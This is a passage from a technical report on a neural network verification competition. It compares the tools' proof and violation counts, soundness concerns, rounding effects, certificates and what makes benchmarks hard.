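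SobolBox nevertheless got full marks on LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, with 59 proofs and one violation. Eight other tools reported the same totals, so the 59 properties very probably hold. But SobolBox's perfect score does not show that it can prove anything. It also got full marks on TLL Verify Bench, a synthetic benchmark whose networks have only two inputs.

cGAN was less forgiving. SobolBox answered all 21 instances there, with nine proofs, ten violations and two penalties. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 12 violations, so the two penalties were probably false proofs of properties that the other tools refuted. SobolBox's accepted proofs also exceeded the eight that each of those tools completed. At least one may therefore have no support except sampling.

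A much larger unconfirmed result comes from ACT, a tool by researchers at the University of New South Wales. The ViT benchmark has 200 instances on two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each property allows every pixel to change by up to one step on the 255-step scale, and each instance has a 100-second time limit.

| Tool | Proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
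| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| N2V | 20 |

ACT typically took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per instance, including on many instances where every other tool timed out. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result.

ACT may have a technique that suits these networks, which have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its developers mention no special method for transformers in their description of the tool. On other image benchmarks, ACT did much worse than the leading tools. For example, it proved 35 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

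ACT's results on the distribution-shift benchmark are also a reason for caution. The six tools that decided every instance all reported 64 true properties and eight violations. ACT had 64 accepted proofs, one accepted violation and seven penalties. It could have got these totals by reporting "proved" for all but one instance, or by finding all eight violations but writing invalid counterexamples for seven of them.

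The ViT benchmark could not easily expose such an error, because the α,β-CROWN team had already removed images on which a strong attack (1,000 restarts of 100 steps each) found a counterexample. The team warns that this version may not reveal unsound tools. No tool found a violation in any of the 200 instances, so nobody has shown any of ACT's answers to be false. But up to 77 of ACT's proofs have no confirmation from α,β-CROWN, so α,β-CROWN's rate of 61.5% is the safer measure of readiness. Other teams could test the unconfirmed properties by searching for counterexamples for hours instead of seconds.

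### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench avoids this uncertainty because the α,β-CROWN team designed some of the benchmark's 60 properties to have a violation that projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, has difficulty finding. PGD repeatedly changes the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. It would miss the spike in the earlier example because the output is flat almost everywhere.

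| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| N2V | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple searches for violations only with PGD and found none, so hiding the violations worked against a simple attack. α,β-CROWN found the most violations, although its developers had an advantage because they knew how they had hidden them. It also received a penalty on its own team's benchmark and finished behind Vibecheck. CORA found no violations and reported no false proofs. It left those instances undecided, as a sound tool should when it runs out of time.

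The answers in SAT ReLU are also known in advance, because Manino generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly, and PyRAT decided 89, all correctly. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future editions. For now, a tool loses points for a false proof on such a benchmark only if another tool finds the counterexample.

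Both benchmarks use only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU, which are common building blocks. A tool has separate code to bound each type of operation, so it can have a perfect record on ReLU networks and still have errors in its code for a transformer's attention step or a power grid's sines and cosines. The research that inspired SoundnessBench also covered vision transformers. Adding such networks to the competition would directly test results like ACT's.

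Agreement between tools is also evidence that a result is correct, but it is weaker evidence when the tools share code or authors. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use auto_LiRPA, a library for linear bounds, and a bug in that library could lead both to the same false proof. One Stony Brook group wrote both Vibecheck and nnenum, and one Vanderbilt group wrote both NNV and N2V. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck is stronger evidence because separate teams wrote them, though they use many of the same mathematical methods.

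### Proofs that another program can check

A tool could produce a certificate, a file with enough detail for a second, simpler program to check its proof. Ladner and colleagues cite several groups working on such certificates, including the NeuralSAT team.

The small network from the start shows what a certificate might contain. It computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the property is that y stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5. The certificate first lists the cases into which the tool split the problem, here x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. For each case it then gives a short calculation that rules out a counterexample. In the first case:

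1.5 ≤ y, y = x and x ≤ 1 together give 1.5 ≤ 1

The second case works the same way with −x. The checking program confirms that the two cases cover every permitted input and that each calculation ends in a contradiction. It can be much shorter than a verifier and easier to trust because it does not have to search for good splits or tight bounds. It could also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

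In larger problems, each contradiction combines many inequalities. The tool multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number and adds the results to get an impossible inequality, such as 0.5 ≤ 0. The certificate only needs to contain those multipliers.

The main difficulty is the size of the certificates. Branch-and-bound can produce millions of cases, and a certificate has to account for all of them. Among the quadrotor proofs by Zhou and colleagues with a known number of subproblems, the longest had 1.1 billion. Even at 100 bytes per subproblem, its certificate would take up 110 gigabytes. Certificates would be far more manageable for most ACAS Xu or Collins instances, which take only seconds.

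### When rounding changes the answer

Even a correct counterexample may not hold on every computer. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. This happens because computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A property that requires the sum to be at most 0.6 fails only in the first order. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, often in a different order from an ordinary processor.

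The organisers published two sets of results for 2025, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

But a tolerance can let two tools earn points for opposite answers. If the organisers loosen a true property slightly, it may become false, so one tool could prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the loosened one.

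In 2026 the organisers therefore began checking a counterexample's input and output separately. The input must meet the original limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input on an ordinary processor, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The counterexample earns full points if the output breaks the property exactly or within a tolerance of 0.0001, but it can overturn another tool's proof only if the break is exact. Two tools can therefore still earn points for contradictory answers, as in the cruise-control benchmark.

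The same tolerance is stricter on some benchmarks than on others because their outputs have different scales. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference calculation is rounded, so changing the software cannot settle every borderline case.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. α,β-CROWN's bounds are mathematically valid, but the tool computes them with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that two of the tool's branch-and-bound methods ignore rounding errors completely. When tested on networks with planted backdoors, or hidden faults, one method wrongly declared 97% of the test images safe. The other wrongly declared 97 images safe and stopped with an error on the remaining three.

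Rounding can hide a fault from a verifier. Suppose a neuron computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but the 32-bit floating-point format cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Later layers could use this difference to change the network's behaviour on one type of machine. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would analyse only the behaviour that results from 1.

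Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch, and in most networks rounding changes the output only slightly. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5, if tests or analysis show that the rounding error stays well below the 0.01 difference. Very large weights make this harder because they magnify small errors. The risk is also greater when the network comes from a supplier the engineer has no reason to trust.

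PyRAT accounts for rounding only when it runs on a CPU. It competed in 2025 on a machine without a GPU, but in 2026 the team switched to a machine with one, so some of its latest proofs may not account for rounding.

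## What separates the solved benchmarks from the rest

α,β-CROWN decided 2,358 of the 2,376 application-derived instances in 2026, or 99.2%. It had or shared the highest solve rate on all 19 benchmarks, so the table gives its results. The column "Tools above 90%" leaves out SobolBox, whose proofs rest on sampling.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Tools above 90% | Average limit |
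|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 9 | 116 s |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | – | – | 46 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100 s |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | – | – | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 100 s |
| Collins RUL CNN | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 348 s |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 111 s |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 600 s |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 27 s |
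| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 900 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | – | – | 34 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 100 s |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 90 s |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 3 | 20 s |
| MalBeWare | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,096 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 100 s |
| Smart Turn | 20 million | – | 0 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 100 s |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 210 s |
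| YOLO | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 300 s |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 480 s |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 | 4 | 350 s |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1,030 s |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3,600 s |
| **Total** | | | **1,370** | **988** | **18** | | |

A dash in the table means that Ladner and colleagues list no usable figure. For YOLO, they list 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, which can't be right for a single network that takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. The table instead gives 8,112 inputs (52 × 52 × 3).

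α,β-CROWN typically needs only a small part of the time limit, for example about 1.5 of the 116 seconds on ACAS Xu and 2 to 4 of the 600 seconds on ml4acopf.

Most of the tool's failures were outside these applications. It left 209 regular-track instances without an accepted answer, and 207 of them were in benchmarks that involve images. It decided 79.6% of the instances in the seven standard image benchmarks.

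### Number of parameters

Network size explains very little about which benchmarks are solved. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, and only two tools proved anything on it. VGGNet16 has 138 million, about 500,000 times as many, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

VGGNet16 classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Its properties allow changes to as little as one pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values, and a script picks the pixels at random. If only one pixel varies, it affects 9 × 64 = 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons, because the layer applies 64 filters that each look at windows of 3 by 3 pixels. The layer's other neurons keep the values they have for the original photograph. The pixel's influence spreads in later layers, but the output still depends only on the pixel's three colour values.

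Parameter count is also a poor guide to how many neurons a tool might have to split. About 103 million of the 138 million parameters are in one layer, which connects 25,088 values to only 4,096 neurons.

Changes to the whole image are much harder to verify. After the 2022 competition, Brix and colleagues listed them as an open challenge for networks of this size, because a tool needs a lot of memory to track so many neurons. The three VGGNet16 proofs that took α,β-CROWN over 1,000 seconds in 2026 may be the ones in which the most pixels vary, though Ladner and colleagues do not report which property each time belongs to.

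A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion about size. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. In one design, the first layers turn the whole permitted region into a single point. For an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, this function always gives 2:

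2 + max(0, 0.4 − x) + max(0, x − 0.6)

The rest of the network can then be as large as the designer likes, because its input never changes. Four of the five tools tested proved every instance of this kind, in about four to six seconds on average. The fifth, nnenum, did not support the design.

### Number of inputs and width of their ranges

A small number of varying inputs is a much better predictor of success. In eight of the 30 benchmarks, at most 30 inputs vary. α,β-CROWN decided all but one of their 1,510 instances, including some on networks with up to 68 million parameters. The exception is from cGAN.

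A benchmark with many inputs can still be solved. MalBeWare has 4,096 inputs and MetaRoom 5,376, both more than CIFAR-100, which has 3,072 and of which α,β-CROWN decided only 80%. The width of each input's range also matters. MetaRoom covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, which should change most pixels very little.

Counting inputs can also overstate the difficulty, because a network may ignore most of them. Troxell and colleagues therefore measure how the network's sensitivity is spread across its inputs. At a given point, let g₁ to gₙ be the rates at which the safety margin changes with each input. The effective dimension is then:

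(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

If only one of four inputs matters, with rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the result is 16/16 = 1. If all four matter equally, each with a rate of 1, the result is 16/4 = 4. Troxell and colleagues average this over many sampled points. In Oval21, an older image benchmark, seven consecutive instances had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools could prove each one.

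### Unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons, whose state the bounds don't determine, seems an obvious measure of difficulty because each one can add cases to check. Li and Nguyen tested this measure directly in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, using ReluSplitter, the program behind the competition benchmark of the same name.

ReluSplitter replaces a stable neuron with three neurons that together compute the same value. In Li and Nguyen's example, the original neuron is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1), and the sum inside it always lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active. ReluSplitter picks a point inside that range, 4.5, and builds:

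a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
output = max(0, a − b + 4.5)

The difference a − b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so the output is the same as before. But a and b can now each be active or inactive. The example network had two unstable neurons and now has four, which raises the number of possible cases from 4 to 16.

These replacements also make the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built a comparison version with the same extra neurons but no extra instability. The table gives the average run time relative to the original network.

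| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, larger only | α,β-CROWN, destabilized | NeuralSAT, larger only | NeuralSAT, destabilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.85 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.11 | 6.39 |
| Oval21 | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.11 | 9.83 |
| SRI ResNet | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.07 | 4.94 |

In most cases the extra neurons added little time until they were unstable. A few instances account for much of the increase in time. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN's median time rose by 10%, but one instance took about 150 times as long.

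The ACAS Xu row is the most informative because destabilizing the neurons did not slow α,β-CROWN at all. These networks have only five inputs, so a tool can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Troxell and colleagues found the same pattern in their own instances and two older benchmarks, where the share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the effective dimension was small. Verification is hard when a network has both many unstable neurons and many inputs that matter, as image classifiers often do.

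Loose bounds are a separate obstacle. Troxell and colleagues compare the smallest safety margin they find by sampling with the margin that plain interval bounds guarantee. In the two-neuron network introduced at the start, y never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the true margin is 0.5. Interval bounds allow y to reach 2, which gives a margin of −0.5. The gap between the two margins is 1, twice the true margin. On the last 16 instances of the MNIST benchmark, the gap was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin.

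### Functions other than ReLU

The traffic-sign benchmark has the clearest example of a function that tools cannot handle well. Its networks are meant for devices with little computing power, and they use the sign function to turn values into −1 or 1. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. For the same input, the sign function's output could be either −1 or 1, a range 200 times as wide. The sign function is also flat on both sides of 0, so ordinary attacks have no slope to follow.

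The benchmark tests three networks on three images each, with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps in every pixel. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved any instance free of violations. A violation within one step is also a violation within 15, so the nine open instances are probably the nine that allow only one step, though Ladner and colleagues do not say which ones remain open.

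Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies values that all depend on the input, so it involves the same kind of nonlinear products as the power-flow equations. The ViT benchmark's transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, against 2.5 to 3.8 million for the CIFAR-100 networks. Yet α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of the ViT instances, compared with 76% of the CIFAR-100 instances without a known violation. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in both training and images.

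Verifiers can sometimes handle attention. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 attention instances that Troxell and colleagues constructed. Some of cGAN's networks also include a vision transformer, but those networks have only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN left one cGAN instance undecided.

When networks use unusual functions, fewer tools do well, but the best tool can still solve nearly every instance. α,β-CROWN decided 98.6% of ml4acopf, which uses sines and cosines, but only one other tool passed 90%. Sigmoids are less of a problem, since six tools decided every instance of the distribution-shift benchmark, which uses sigmoids. Some failures come from missing support rather than mathematical difficulty. Bright, for example, currently supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

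### Training and the choice of images

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a method that reduces the number of unstable neurons and tightens their bounds. Networks trained this way remained verifiable as the permitted changes to the input grew, while networks trained with other methods did not.

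The Challenging Certified Training benchmark seems to contradict this, because its six networks come from a leading method for training provably robust classifiers. But its solve rate of 63% mostly reflects Kaulen's deliberate choice of hard images. His first run of α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds, gives the results without that selection:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
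|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Timeouts make up 4.99% of the 60,000 queries but 30% of the competition instances. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 instances in 2026. Only 24 of the 60 had taken less than 100 seconds in the first run, so it must have decided at least 14 of the 36 harder ones.

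Timeouts can still matter to someone choosing between networks. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network is robust on at least 66.0% of the images, and on 72.6% if every timed-out property is true. The range for the wide network is 60.3% to 74.6%. The tool proves robustness on fewer images for the wide network, but that network may still be the more robust of the two, and the tool cannot determine which is within 1,000 seconds per image.

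For the networks in the table trained for changes of up to 8/255, verification timed out on only 1.3% of the images, but their accuracy was below 58%. An engineer who needs a more accurate network may have to accept more undecided properties.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks also had training designed to help verification, and their proposers also removed the images that were easiest to verify. The best solve rate was higher on TinyImageNet (89%) than on CIFAR-100 (80%), even though TinyImageNet has twice as many classes and about three times as many inputs. The proposers used similar filters, but each filter depends on what plain CROWN could prove for that network, so the remaining images may differ in difficulty.

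### Too easy or too hard to measure progress

α,β-CROWN decided every instance in 14 of the 19 application-derived benchmarks. These can show whether other tools are catching up, but they can't record any further improvement in the best tool's solve rate. The traffic-sign benchmark has the opposite problem, since a tool could get much better at proofs for such networks and still prove nothing.

Li and Nguyen similarly argue that many of the competition's earlier benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Their experiment shows how easy instances can hide differences between tools. They began with 41 MNIST instances that all four tools could solve. After ReluSplitter destabilized the networks, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, but nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13.

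The same program can also make an easy instance too hard. On the two larger image benchmarks, 55 of the destabilized instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved. The competition's own ReluSplitter benchmark, however, is now too easy for the two leading tools, which decided all 120 instances in 2026.

### When only proofs count

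A solve rate counts proofs and violations equally, although an attack can find a violation without exact verification. On four application-derived benchmarks (monotonic ACAS Xu, Smart Turn, traffic signs and Collins Aerospace), every decided instance is a violation, and three of the four have a solve rate of 100%.

One way to separate the solved benchmarks from the others is to exclude every instance with a known violation and count how many of the remaining instances α,β-CROWN proved.

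| Benchmark | Solve rate | Proved, of those without a known violation |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 99.0% | 93 of 94 (98.9%) |
| ml4acopf | 98.6% | 62 of 63 (98.4%) |
| cGAN | 95.2% | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |
| YOLO | 91.7% | 66 of 72 (91.7%) |
| TinyImageNet | 88.5% | 139 of 161 (86.3%) |
| CORA | 84.4% | 25 of 53 (47.2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | 127 of 167 (76.0%) |
| Traffic signs | 80.0% | 0 of 9 (0%) |
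| Challenging Certified Training | 63.3% | 27 of 49 (55.1%) |
| ViT | 61.5% | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |

CORA and the traffic signs change most. In CORA, 127 of the 180 instances are violations, and α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the other 53, even though CORA's fully connected networks and smaller images make it look easier than TinyImageNet. Some of the unproved properties may also be false, so the tool's success rate on true properties could be higher than it appears from the table.

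Tools differ much more in how many proofs they complete than in how many violations they find. In the regular track, eight tools, including α,β-CROWN itself, found at least 80% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but only four completed at least 80% as many proofs. N2V ranked fourth for violations, with 1,045, but tenth for proofs, with 632.

In 2021, the competition awarded one point instead of ten for a violation that a simple attack could find, but the organisers dropped this rule the next year. On safeNLP in 2026, SuperSimple's basic attack found all 662 known violations. If each of those had earned one point, SuperSimple's score on that benchmark would have been 47 instead of 76.

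### What most tools can do

The best result on each benchmark may depend on a single tool. Ranking the tools on each application-derived benchmark by number of proofs, then adding up the proofs at each rank across benchmarks, shows how quickly the results fall off. A tool that did not enter a benchmark counts as zero, and SobolBox is again left out.

| Rank on each benchmark | Proofs | Share of the best |
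|---|---|---|
| Best | 1,370 | 100% |
| Second | 1,348 | 98% |
| Third | 1,209 | 88% |
| Seventh | 745 | 54% |

The second-best tool completes nearly as many proofs as the best, but a typical tool completes only about half as many. Some of the drop comes from tools that never entered or do not support a network's operations. In either case, an engineer with such a network has fewer tools shown to work on it.

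At least seven tools decided more than 90% of five benchmarks: ACAS Xu, Collins RUL CNN, LinearizeNN, MalBeWare and MetaRoom. In each, few inputs vary or the changes are small. A practitioner can reasonably expect to get proofs of this kind now, at least for ordinary ReLU networks, and can check the answer with a tool from a separate team.

At the other extreme, at most two tools exceeded 90% on isomorphic ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, Smart Turn and YOLO. The 90% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since Vibecheck and NeuralSAT both reached 88.9% on YOLO. Even so, a practitioner with a network like these should run a trial, preferably without settings tuned for the competition, before promising a proof.

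Licences also affect which tools are available. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some benchmarks, and Vibecheck lists it as a requirement. PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research. N2V is fully open-source and SuperSimple needs no external licence, but both complete far fewer proofs.
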